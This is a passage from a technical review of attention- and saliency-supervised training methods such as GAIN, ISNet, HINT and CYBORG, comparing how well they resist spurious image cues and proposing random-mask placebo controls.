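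### A gate trained only on labels

Bassi and colleagues tested the attention-gated Sononet, a network developed for ultrasound images, but not an attention branch network. The Sononet is a related design that multiplies its features by attention values learned from class labels alone, as an attention branch network does before anyone corrects its maps.

This network relied on the shapes more than the ordinary one did. In all three collections, it scored higher than the ordinary network with the shapes in place and lower with them removed or swapped, although the difference on faces without shapes was within the margin of error. With the shapes in place, removed and swapped, it scored 0.956, 0.214 and 0.019 on the dogs, 0.943, 0.386 and 0.047 on the X-rays, and 0.985, 0.616 and 0.326 on the faces.

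As in an attention branch network, a gate trained on labels amplifies any feature that helps predict them, and a white triangle helps a great deal. The comparison is inexact because the Sononet builds on VGG-16, whereas the ordinary network for the X-rays and faces was a DenseNet, and because the Sononet has no separate branch with its own classification loss. The experiment also does not show whether hand-corrected maps would have helped.

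### X-rays from other hospitals

Planted shapes are easy to control but artificial, so Bassi and colleagues also trained the networks on ordinary X-rays and tested them on X-rays from other hospitals. The COVID-19 training images came from a hospital in Brescia, Italy, and the pneumonia and healthy images came from Stanford, so anything peculiar to one hospital's images could reveal the diagnosis. The test images came from Spain, the United States and China.

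For tuberculosis, the positive training X-rays came from an international collection, mostly from Georgia, Ukraine, Belarus and Moldova, and the healthy ones again came from Stanford. The test X-rays came from Shenzhen in China and Montgomery County in Maryland. Both places supplied X-rays of healthy and infected patients, so a classifier could not diagnose them just by recognizing the source. This makes the tuberculosis test less confounded than the COVID-19 test, in which each diagnosis still came from its own set of hospitals.

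| Network | COVID-19 elsewhere, F1 | COVID-19 elsewhere, AUROC | Tuberculosis, familiar sources, F1 | Tuberculosis elsewhere, F1 | Tuberculosis elsewhere, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.546 | 0.808 | above 0.985 | 0.566 | 0.576 |
| Extended GAIN | 0.466 | 0.724 | 0.982 | 0.599 | 0.676 |
| RRR | 0.550 | 0.775 | 0.839 | 0.663 | 0.728 |
| Segment, then classify | 0.645 | 0.833 | 0.955 | 0.576 | 0.667 |
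| ISNet | 0.773 | 0.952 | 0.974 | 0.738 | 0.809 |

On COVID-19, extended GAIN did worse than ordinary training by both measures. It classified 1,814 of the 3,180 X-rays correctly, while the ordinary network classified 1,982 correctly. Its F1 score was lower mostly because of the healthy patients. It recognized 81 of the 370 as healthy, compared with 211 for the ordinary network. GAIN did better on pneumonia, classifying 526 of 1,295 cases correctly, compared with 381 for the ordinary network.

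On tuberculosis, GAIN's F1 score was 0.982 on new patients from the sources it had trained on but only 0.599 on patients from elsewhere. The latter is slightly above the ordinary network's 0.566, but the confidence intervals overlap. Bassi and colleagues conclude that GAIN did not strongly improve generalization. GAIN's advantage on patients from elsewhere is clearer in AUROC, which depends only on how a network ranks the patients. Its confidence interval (0.638 to 0.714) lies wholly above the ordinary network's (0.536 to 0.616), and it did about as well as the two-network system.

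The two measures differ because of where the cut-off between the diagnoses fell. GAIN recognized 88 percent of the healthy patients but only 37 percent of those with tuberculosis, which lowered its F1 score even though its ranking had improved. Bassi and colleagues used the standard cut-off for every network because, in early trials, choosing one on familiar images made results on the new hospitals worse and less predictable. A clinic would have the same difficulty choosing a cut-off, and a network that misses 63 percent of tuberculosis cases is of little use. Still, GAIN's training seems to have made the network rely somewhat more on evidence that is also valid at other hospitals.

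Hospitals differ in their patients, machines and severity of disease as well as in image backgrounds, so a lower score on another hospital's X-rays does not prove that a network was looking outside the lungs. Bassi and colleagues trained networks on X-rays of several lung conditions from a single hospital and tested them on X-rays from another. The ordinary network's AUROC fell from 0.802 to 0.720. In the tuberculosis experiment, which used mixed sources, it fell from 0.999 to 0.576. Much of that larger drop therefore probably came from mixing sources rather than from changing hospitals.

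Ignoring the background helps only if the background was misleading the network. In the single-hospital experiment, the ISNet scored 0.687 on the new hospital, no better than ordinary training. On the photographs of faces without planted shapes, the ordinary network scored 0.802, GAIN 0.788 and the ISNet 0.795, and the differences were within the margin of error.

### A success with 120 dog breeds

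GAIN did much better in a later experiment by the same group. In *Faster ISNet*, Bassi and colleagues used photographs of all 120 breeds in the dog collection and planted in the background a number that identified the breed. They measured the AUROC, averaged over pairs of breeds.

| Network | Number in place | Removed | Swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.000 | 0.547 | 0.454 |
| RRR | 0.941 | 0.569 | 0.465 |
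| Extended GAIN | 0.804 | 0.803 | 0.803 |
| Segment, then classify | 0.896 | 0.897 | 0.897 |
| Dual ISNet | 0.905 | 0.905 | 0.905 |
| Ordinary, trained without numbers | – | 0.809 | – |

The ordinary network learned to read the numbers perfectly but learned almost nothing about dogs. GAIN did not use the numbers. RRR was less affected than GAIN by the planted shapes in the first set of dogs, but it failed here, so neither method is reliably better.

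GAIN scored 0.803, practically the same as the 0.809 of an ordinary network trained without the planted numbers. Bassi and colleagues describe GAIN as having traded accuracy for robustness because the two-network system and the best ISNets scored about 0.9. Those methods may have scored higher because erasing or ignoring cluttered backgrounds makes it easier to learn 120 similar breeds from limited data. One of the new ISNet versions also scored only 0.799 until the researchers added further losses on its intermediate layers.

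GAIN succeeded with 120 breeds but failed with three, which is puzzling. Each breed had about 100 training pictures in both cases, but the larger task had 40 times as many pictures in all from which the network could learn what dogs look like. Its cue was also harder to learn, because it required telling 120 numbers apart rather than a triangle from a circle. The network may therefore have learned to use the dogs' appearance before it came to rely on the cue. The three-breed task used a VGG-19 and the 120-breed task a ResNet-50, but the ResNet's final pooling layer cannot be the whole explanation, because GAIN also failed on X-rays with a DenseNet, which has the same kind of layer.

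*Faster ISNet* also gives GAIN's COVID-19 score of 0.466, but this figure comes from the earlier study, so it is not a second failure.

### Whether the comparison was fair to GAIN

The inventors of the ISNet, a rival method, reported all of GAIN's failures on planted shapes and X-rays. They had more reason to make their own method work than to make GAIN work, so the details of how they trained GAIN matter.

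Bassi and colleagues treated GAIN generously in several respects. They gave it a mask for every training image, while Li and colleagues had masks for only a small part of their data. They took the map from the last convolutional layer, as the original does. For both map losses, they tried weights of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 and compared the settings on validation images with and without the shapes. They kept the original weights because no others did significantly better. The success with 120 breeds also makes it unlikely that the group cannot train GAIN properly.

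The ISNet's advantage does not seem to come from more delicate tuning either. On the three dog breeds, the gap between its scores on the three tests closed once the heatmap loss made up about 30 percent of the total loss, and the scores changed little up to 70 percent.

However, Bassi and colleagues never set the weight of the attention mining loss below 1 in their search, so they did not test the external supervision loss alone. The two losses can conflict on a white triangle, just as they do on the water around a boat. Bassi and colleagues suggest that the mining loss may be why GAIN's attention spread across most of the image. Without that loss, GAIN might have done better, at least on the X-rays, where it barely learned to classify.

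They did test another method, hierarchical attention mining, which despite its name trains Grad-CAM maps without a mining loss. It compares the maps with marked lesions and requires the map for each disease to fit inside a map for "anything abnormal". On chest X-rays with planted shapes, its AUROC was 0.951, and it fell to 0.627 when the shapes were removed. An ordinary DenseNet fell from 0.970 to 0.622, so the method gave practically no protection, although its maps matched the lesions well. The ISNet's AUROC stayed at 0.70.

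This suggests that removing the mining loss would not have been enough to fix GAIN, but the comparison was unequal because the ISNet had a lung mask for every image. The other method had 1,769 lesion masks for 112,179 X-rays, so more than 98 percent of the X-rays had no mask showing where the lesions were. Its inventors designed it to locate lesions and never claimed that it resists background cues.

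The ISNet and GAIN differ in their losses as well as their heatmaps. GAIN's loss averages the squared error over the whole picture, so a shape that covers 1 percent of an X-ray can add only about 0.01 to that average, or 0.1 after multiplying by the weight of 10. The ISNet's loss can instead sort the background values and give the brightest ones the most weight. In the X-ray experiments, each value counted 0.9 times as much as the one before it, so roughly the ten brightest pixels dominated the result, and a small bright shape still raised the loss when the rest of a large background was dark.

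This difference is probably not the main reason for GAIN's failure. On the three dog breeds, the ISNet gave all background values equal weight and still resisted the shapes. GAIN's maps were also already dark over the shapes, so a heavier penalty on small bright spots would have changed little.

The starting weights may matter more. Li and colleagues started from ImageNet weights, whereas Bassi and colleagues started from random ones, so their networks had to learn about dogs from 240 photographs while a shape in the corner indicated the class. Even without the shapes, an ordinary network trained this way reached only 0.556. An attention loss can discourage a network from using a cue, but the network needs other features to rely on.

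Bassi and colleagues chose random weights because they considered the effect of pretraining too dependent on the data. To show this, they trained a vision transformer on images with planted shapes, with and without ImageNet pretraining. On the faces, pretraining raised its score without shapes from 0.645 to 0.726 but lowered its score with swapped shapes from 0.531 to 0.456. On the X-rays, pretraining lowered the score with swapped shapes from 0.327 to 0.031. The pretrained network had also become better at recognizing the shapes. Pretraining alone therefore doesn't prevent a network from relying on the background, although it could still help when combined with a loss that steers the network away from it. None of these experiments tried GAIN with pretrained weights.

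The cues also differed in reliability. Boats in PASCAL VOC usually appear with water, but some do not, and some pictures of water contain no boat. Relying on water raises the classification loss on these exceptions, which pushes the network toward using the boat itself. The planted shapes had no exceptions in training, so only the map loss discouraged the network from using them. GAIN may well be more useful against a cue that is common than against one that is always present.

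Settling these questions would take experiments that change one choice at a time, as *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* (2023) does. It compares networks, layers and losses on PASCAL VOC and COCO, two large collections of everyday photographs, and includes guidance through Grad-CAM. It also replaces careful boxes with deliberately enlarged ones, which are quicker to draw. For background cues it uses Waterbirds-100, a dataset whose training images always show water birds against water and land birds against land. Like the planted shapes, this cue has no exceptions in training, but it fills the picture around the bird, while the shapes sit in a corner.

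## Comparisons with random cues, and whether better maps go with better generalization

With 78 boat masks, extended GAIN recognized twice as many boats on land as the ordinary network did. The masks may have helped by showing where the boats were. But any extra loss makes it harder for a network to fit its training labels, and that alone can improve its answers on unfamiliar pictures (regularization). A placebo control can separate the two explanations by training another network with the same loss but with random regions in place of the marked ones. The best-known controls of this kind come from visual question answering, where a model answers written questions about pictures.

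### HINT and its ranking loss

Models that answer questions about pictures often ignore the picture. If most bananas in the training data are yellow, a model can answer "yellow" to any question about the colour of bananas. The VQA-CPv2 dataset reveals this because its usual answers differ between the training and test sets. For questions that begin "What sport", for example, the most common answer might be "tennis" in the training set and "volleyball" in the test set.

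Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Taking a HINT*, trained a model called UpDn to rely on the same parts of a picture as people do. UpDn receives a list of regions from an object detector. For about 6 percent of the data, the researchers had records of which parts of a blurred picture people sharpened to answer a question about it. They used these records to give each region a human importance score, which is the average human attention inside the region divided by the sum of the averages inside and outside it. The network's own importance score for a region, $\alpha_r$, is the sum of the gradients of the correct answer's score with respect to that region's features.

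The two scores have different scales, so HINT compares only their order:

$$L=\sum_{(r',r)\in S}\lvert\alpha_{r'}-\alpha_r\rvert+\lambda L_{task}$$

$S$ contains every pair of regions that the network ranks in the opposite order from people, and $L_{task}$ is the ordinary loss for wrong answers. Suppose people rank the bananas first, a hand second and the market stall last, while the network scores them 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6. The stall outscores the bananas by 0.3 and the hand by 0.5, so the ranking loss is 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8. The loss falls to zero once the network's order matches people's.

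On VQA-CPv2, HINT raised accuracy from 39.49 to 46.73 percent. Applying the same ranking loss to UpDn's attention weights, which determine how much of each region reaches the later layers, left accuracy at 39.37 percent. Selvaraju and colleagues explain that the later layers can still ignore what the attention passes on. When they hid regions one at a time, the effect on the answer had a rank correlation of 0.10 with the attention weights and 0.48 with the gradient scores. The later layers of an attention branch network can also ignore what its attention map passes on.

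### The same gains from random regions

In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) repeated the experiment with three kinds of wrong cue. "Irrelevant" cues reversed the human scores, so the least important regions became the most important. "Fixed random" cues gave each region a random score once, and "redrawn" cues redrew the scores every epoch. The researchers also tested SCR, a related method by Wu and Mooney that penalizes a model when an unimportant region influences the correct answer more than an important one.

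The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs except in the published rows. VQAv2 is the original dataset, in which the usual answers stay the same.

| Training | VQA-CPv2, training | VQA-CPv2, test | VQAv2, training | VQAv2, validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn alone | 84.0 | 40.1 | 83.4 | 64.4 |
| HINT, published | – | 46.7 | – | 63.4 |
| SCR, published | – | 49.5 | – | 62.2 |
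| HINT, human cues | 73.9 | 48.2 | 75.7 | 61.3 |
| SCR, human cues | 75.9 | 49.1 | 77.9 | 61.3 |
| HINT, irrelevant cues | 71.2 | 48.0 | 73.5 | 60.3 |
| SCR, irrelevant cues | 75.7 | 49.2 | 74.1 | 59.1 |
| HINT, fixed random cues | 72.0 | 48.1 | 73.0 | 59.5 |
| SCR, fixed random cues | 70.0 | 49.1 | 78.0 | 61.4 |
| HINT, redrawn cues | 71.9 | 48.1 | 72.9 | 59.4 |
| SCR, redrawn cues | 69.6 | 49.2 | 78.1 | 61.5 |
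| Zero targets, fixed 1% of data | 78.0 | 48.9 | 80.1 | 62.6 |
| Zero targets, changing 1% of data | 77.6 | 48.5 | 80.0 | 62.6 |
| Zero targets, all data | 75.7 | 48.2 | 79.9 | 62.4 |

On the VQA-CPv2 test, every version of HINT scored about 8 points above UpDn, and the versions differed by at most 0.2 points. SCR gained about 9 points regardless of which cues it used. The human cues therefore account for almost none of the gain in overall accuracy.

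Shrestha and colleagues attribute the gain to regularization. All the methods lowered accuracy on the training questions, and the researchers argue that the models came to rely less on which answers had been common in training. This helps on VQA-CPv2, where the common answers change between training and test, but hurts on VQAv2, where they stay the same. The results by question type support this account. UpDn scored only 41.1 percent on yes-or-no questions, because "no" was more common in training and "yes" in the test. HINT raised this to 65.2 percent with human cues and 66.9 percent with fixed random ones. Accuracy on counting questions, which require looking at the picture, barely changed.

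The formula also shows how random cues can regularize. If the scores change every epoch, each pair of regions is in the wrong order half the time on average, so the expected ranking loss is

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{r<r'}\lvert\alpha_r-\alpha_{r'}\rvert$$

This penalizes the network for depending on some regions more than others, and it contains no information about which regions matter.

To show that cues were unnecessary, Shrestha and colleagues replaced them with a second loss that trains the model to give every answer a score of zero, including the right one. If the two losses have equal weight, the score for an answer that is certain to be right settles at 0.5 instead of 1. With this crude penalty applied to only 1 percent of the training data, the model reached 48.9 percent accuracy, and its training accuracy fell less than it did with HINT.

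Human cues did have some effect. The model's region scores had a rank correlation with human scores of 0.102 after HINT training on human cues, about 0.05 after HINT training on random cues and 0.011 without HINT. SCR had equal overall scores with human and random cues, but on questions that were neither yes-or-no nor about numbers, it scored 48.0 percent with human cues and 45.1 percent with random ones. The random version made up the difference on yes-or-no questions. Human cues may therefore have preserved some useful visual evidence. Even so, for 70 percent of HINT's correct answers and 80 percent of SCR's, the region with the most influence was not among the three most relevant.

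### Replies and later tests

Ying and colleagues answered this criticism with VisFIS, which combines four losses based on marked regions. They train the model to answer correctly from the marked regions alone, be uncertain when it sees only unmarked regions, have small gradients on unmarked regions, and produce importance scores similar to the human ones. The table gives accuracy in percent on three datasets whose usual answers differ between training and test. The "random hiding" row shows a model trained to answer with randomly chosen regions hidden, without human cues.

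| Training | CLEVR-XAI | GQA | VQA-HAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn alone | 36.80 | 31.80 | 28.76 |
| Random hiding | 39.08 | 31.65 | 29.34 |
| HINT | 37.96 | 31.99 | 27.38 |
| SCR | 37.31 | 31.61 | 28.26 |
| VisFIS, human cues | 43.78 | 34.88 | 31.21 |
| VisFIS, random cues | 33.28 | 29.93 | 27.51 |

VisFIS improves accuracy on all three datasets with correct regions and lowers it with random ones, so the location of the regions matters. Random cues are a harsh comparison, though, because they train the model to answer from regions that may not contain the answer. Random hiding is a fairer one. On CLEVR-XAI, a dataset of computer-generated scenes, it provides about a third of VisFIS's gain over UpDn, and correct regions account for the other 4.7 points.

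Ying and colleagues also randomized the cues for one loss at a time on CLEVR-XAI. Random cues for the similarity loss lowered accuracy from 43.78 to 39.58 percent, while random cues for the gradient penalty did not reduce it (44.20 percent). That penalty resembles RRR, so a benefit from suppressing gradients outside a mask may not depend on the right mask. The models received features of detected objects rather than pixels, so this may not hold for image classifiers.

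A second reply is that the test may not require a model to use the relevant part of the picture. *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA* (Reich and Schultz, 2024) examined this for VQA-CPv2 and three similar tests. On VQA-CPv2, UpDn answered 36.15 percent of the questions correctly without relying properly on the relevant regions, and 14.16 percent correctly while doing so. A method could therefore gain a lot on this test without improving the model's use of the picture, or improve that use and gain little.

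Reich and Schultz built a test in which such shortcuts rarely work. They kept each question but changed the features of the object it asked about, for example from a cat to a dog, so that the right answer changed. After training on inputs that reliably contained the relevant objects, UpDn's accuracy on this test rose from 16.27 to 64.36 percent, and the share of questions on which it relied on the right regions rose from 27.27 to 66.33 percent. Accuracy and use of the right evidence can evidently improve together when the test requires both. However, the training changed the inputs and didn't apply a loss to a map, so these gains don't support HINT's original result.

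### Placebos for a loss on the map itself

The closest published control to a random-mask test of GAIN comes from CYBORG, a method that uses a loss to train an image classifier's CAM to match human maps. *CYBORG* (2021) compared training with and without this loss on the same 1,821 pictures of faces. *Training Better Deep Learning Models Using Human Saliency* (Boyd, Tinsley and colleagues, 2024) added placebos and two more tasks. Across the three tasks, the networks had to tell real faces from computer-generated ones, real irises from fakes shown to a scanner, and normal chest X-rays from abnormal ones. The human maps came from marks people made on the faces and irises, and from eye trackers that recorded where radiologists looked on the X-rays.

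All three networks (a DenseNet, a ResNet and an Inception network) end with the kind of pooling that makes CAM and Grad-CAM nearly the same, so the loss is close to GAIN's external supervision loss, though GAIN's mining loss is not used. The table gives the AUROC averaged over the three networks, each trained ten times.

| Target for the map | Faces | Irises | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.536 | 0.881 | 0.735 |
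| Random noise | 0.611 | 0.888 | 0.716 |
| Inverted human maps | 0.559 | 0.825 | 0.498 |
| Bright spot in the centre | 0.729 | 0.863 | 0.734 |
| Outline of the face, iris or chest | 0.587 | 0.897 | 0.741 |
| Human maps | 0.696 | 0.922 | 0.757 |

Replacing the human maps with random noise gave less than a fifth of their gain on irises and made the X-ray networks worse. Inverted maps hurt performance on both tasks. This is good evidence that a loss on a CAM can help because it directs the network to the right part of the image.

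The results on faces are less clear. Noise gave nearly half of the human maps' gain on average and about 80 percent of it in the Inception network, which scored 0.555 without a map loss, 0.675 with noise and 0.704 with human maps. For that network, Boyd and colleagues overstate the difference when they write that noise does not come anywhere close to human maps. Inverted maps, which they also describe as worse than no map loss, were worse on faces only in the DenseNet.

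On faces, using the same bright central spot for every picture worked better than using the human maps. Boyd and colleagues explain that they had aligned and cropped the faces, so the spot covered the features that people usually marked. The network needed only a rough location, not a separate map for each picture. The spot lowered the score on irises, where the position of the useful evidence varies.

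The outlines are the nearest equivalent to GAIN's object masks. They gave roughly a third of the human maps' improvement on each task, and on faces they did worse than noise. Human maps mark the details that helped people decide, whereas an outline only excludes the background. This fits extended GAIN's success with the industrial camera, where the boxes marked the distinguishing details.

Human maps are also concentrated in a few places, and that concentration could help regardless of where those places are. *Improving Model's Focus Improves Performance of Deep Learning-Based Synthetic Face Detectors* (2023) reports that CYBORG training lowers the entropy of the CAM, a measure of how widely its brightness is spread. The central spot is a test of this idea because it is concentrated but does not depend on the individual picture. It worked on faces but failed on irises, which suggests that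 concentration alone is not enough.

*Divisive Decisions* (2025) uses inverted human maps as a training target for the CAM of the wrong class, not as a control. This raised the AUROC on generated faces from 0.602 to 0.651 but did not help with irises. No known CYBORG study from 2025 or 2026 uses random or shuffled maps.

### Overlap and generalization across trained models

A second way to test the value of a good map is to train many networks and check whether those with better maps also do better on unfamiliar data. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) did this in *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, using a ResNet-18 and five methods that rely on masks. One method trained the network on pictures with the pixels outside the mask shuffled. ActDiff penalized differences between the network's features for the intact and shuffled pictures, and an adversarial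 method made the two sets of features hard for a second network to tell apart. GradMask and RRR penalized input gradients outside the mask.

The first task was to decide whether a picture contained one cross or two. In training, a small box sat in one bottom corner for one cross and in the other corner for two. The test pictures swapped the corners. The ordinary network learned to use the box and scored an AUROC of about 0 on the swapped pictures. Across methods and repeated runs, networks whose maps overlapped more with the crosses also generalized better. Even on this task, the network trained on shuffled backgrounds was an exception, because it generalized well although its average map still highlighted the box.

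The other two tasks used chest X-rays. In the enlarged-heart task, 90 percent of the sick patients in the training set came from one of two sources, and the test set reversed the proportions. The mask was a circle that excluded the edges of the picture, where the two sources differed visibly. In the pneumonia task, the misleading cue was whether the X-ray beam had passed through the patient from front to back or back to front, and the masks were boxes around the disease.

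The table gives averages over ten runs. Each overlap cell gives the intersection over union for three kinds of map: input gradients, integrated gradients (which add up gradients between a blank picture and the real one) and occlusion.

| Training | Source cue, AUROC | Source cue, overlap | View cue, AUROC | View cue, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 / 0.33 / 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 / 0.05 / 0.08 |
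| Shuffled background | 0.77 | 0.38 / 0.38 / 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 / 0.08 / 0.04 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 / 0.58 / 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 / 0.02 / 0.04 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.36 / 0.32 / 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.10 / 0.05 / 0.07 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 / 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.17 / 0.08 / 0.08 |
| RRR | 0.57 | 0.38 / 0.33 / 0.43 | 0.21 | 0.11 / 0.05 / 0.08 |

With the source cue, ActDiff and GradMask improved both the map and the diagnosis, but shuffling the background gave the best average AUROC with little change in overlap. With the view cue, ActDiff raised the AUROC from 0.20 to 0.68, although its overlap fell on all three maps. GradMask had the best map with this cue but ranked patients no better than chance.

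Viviano and colleagues conclude that maps are unreliable for diagnosing poor generalization. Their data support this, although GradMask's result for the view cue was better than they suggest. The ordinary network's AUROC was 0.20, meaning it usually ranked a healthy patient above a sick one, because the cue's association with disease was reversed in the test data. GradMask raised the AUROC to 0.49, which shows that it greatly reduced the network's reliance on the cue, even though the network still did not learn to recognize pneumonia.

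Without a misleading cue, GradMask raised the overlap for enlarged hearts from 0.48 to 0.55 on input gradients, but the AUROC rose only from 0.93 to 0.94. A better map improves performance little when the network already generalizes well. Similarly, in *Spatial Attention Supervision for Defect Localization*, training defect detectors on masks significantly improved localization in four of eight settings but did not significantly change classification.

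The settings are also hard to choose. Viviano and colleagues chose theirs on validation images in which the misleading cue was already reversed. When they instead gave the validation images the same cue as the training images and fixed the weight of each extra loss at 1, no method exceeded 0.43 on the test with the view cue. Validation scores were still above 0.8 for every method except background shuffling, so someone who didn't know about the cue could easily mistake the result for success.

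Ying and colleagues looked for the same relationship in question-answering models. Across models trained on CLEVR-XAI, the correlation between accuracy and agreement with human maps was only 0.14 ± 0.19. For individual answers, agreement predicted correctness only when the map also passed tests of faithfulness. Among the most faithful maps, answers were right about 90 percent of the time when agreement was highest and about 12.5 percent when it was lowest. Ordinary test accuracy was already a good predictor of which models would do well after the usual answers changed (a correlation of 0.863), and adding measures of agreement and faithfulness did not improve the prediction.

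### What carries over to GAIN and the attention branch network

None of Viviano and colleagues' methods trains a Grad-CAM map or multiplies features by a map, so their scores do not predict how GAIN or an attention branch network would perform. But their explanation applies to both. A mask can only indicate which regions a network should use, and a misleading cue may lie inside those regions. For example, X-rays from two hospitals may differ in contrast or sharpness across the whole image, including the lungs. A network that uses this difference can have a faithful map that lies entirely within the lungs, so GAIN's external supervision loss would not correct its reliance on the difference.

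An attention branch network has the same limitation, because its gate multiplies every channel in a cell by the same number. If one channel responds to a lung shadow and another to the scanner's contrast, increasing the cell's weight strengthens both. The white shapes in Bassi and colleagues' tests were easier to handle because they lay outside the region of interest, so a mask could exclude them.

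### The missing control

A literature search found no random-mask control for GAIN or the attention branch network. Hundal and colleagues used rough CLIP regions for comparison, but these still came from the image, so they were not a true random control. Knights ran a control with mismatched gaze records, but used a vision transformer and mainly tested whether its attention became more human-like.

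For extended GAIN, the experiment would train several copies of a network from the same starting weights for the same number of steps. One copy would train without masks, one with the correct masks, and the others with different kinds of wrong masks. All would keep the mining loss, and the weight on the external supervision loss would be tuned separately for each kind of mask. The test should use pictures of boats on land and of water without boats, as Li and colleagues did, but many more of them.

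Choosing the wrong masks takes some care. If each picture gets a different random mask $H$ every epoch, the expected squared error at a cell with map value $A$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(A-H)^2\big]=(A-\bar H)^2+\mathrm{Var}(H)$$

where $\bar H$ is the average mask value at that cell. The network cannot change the second term, so the loss trains every map towards the average mask. With uniform noise, that average is a flat grey. With real masks swapped between pictures, it is probably a bright patch in the middle, because photographers tend to centre their subjects. Swapped masks would then carry useful information about location, as the central spot did for faces. A second placebo should therefore move the masks to random positions, which keeps their size and shape but makes the average flatter.

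Li and colleagues' scores for boats on land, 42 percent for the ordinary network and 84 percent for extended GAIN, illustrate the possible outcomes. If randomly placed masks also gave about 84 percent, the gain would come from regularization, and nobody would need to draw masks to get it. If they gave 42 percent, the gain would depend on correct locations, and if they gave 63 percent, half of the gain would come from each. Random masks might also do worse than no masks, as random cues did in VisFIS. The network without masks would then be the better baseline, because the gap between correct and random masks would include the harm done by the random ones.

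The same experiment on the attention branch network would pair edited maps with the wrong pictures during the second round of training. The swaps should stay within a class, because a lesion map given to a healthy eye would also contradict the label. The bird networks trained from scratch are a better choice than the ImageNet ones, whose original gain was too small to divide between two causes. Regularization could plausibly explain part of the bird networks' improvement, since Iwayoshi, Adachi and colleagues did better on the same birds without human maps.
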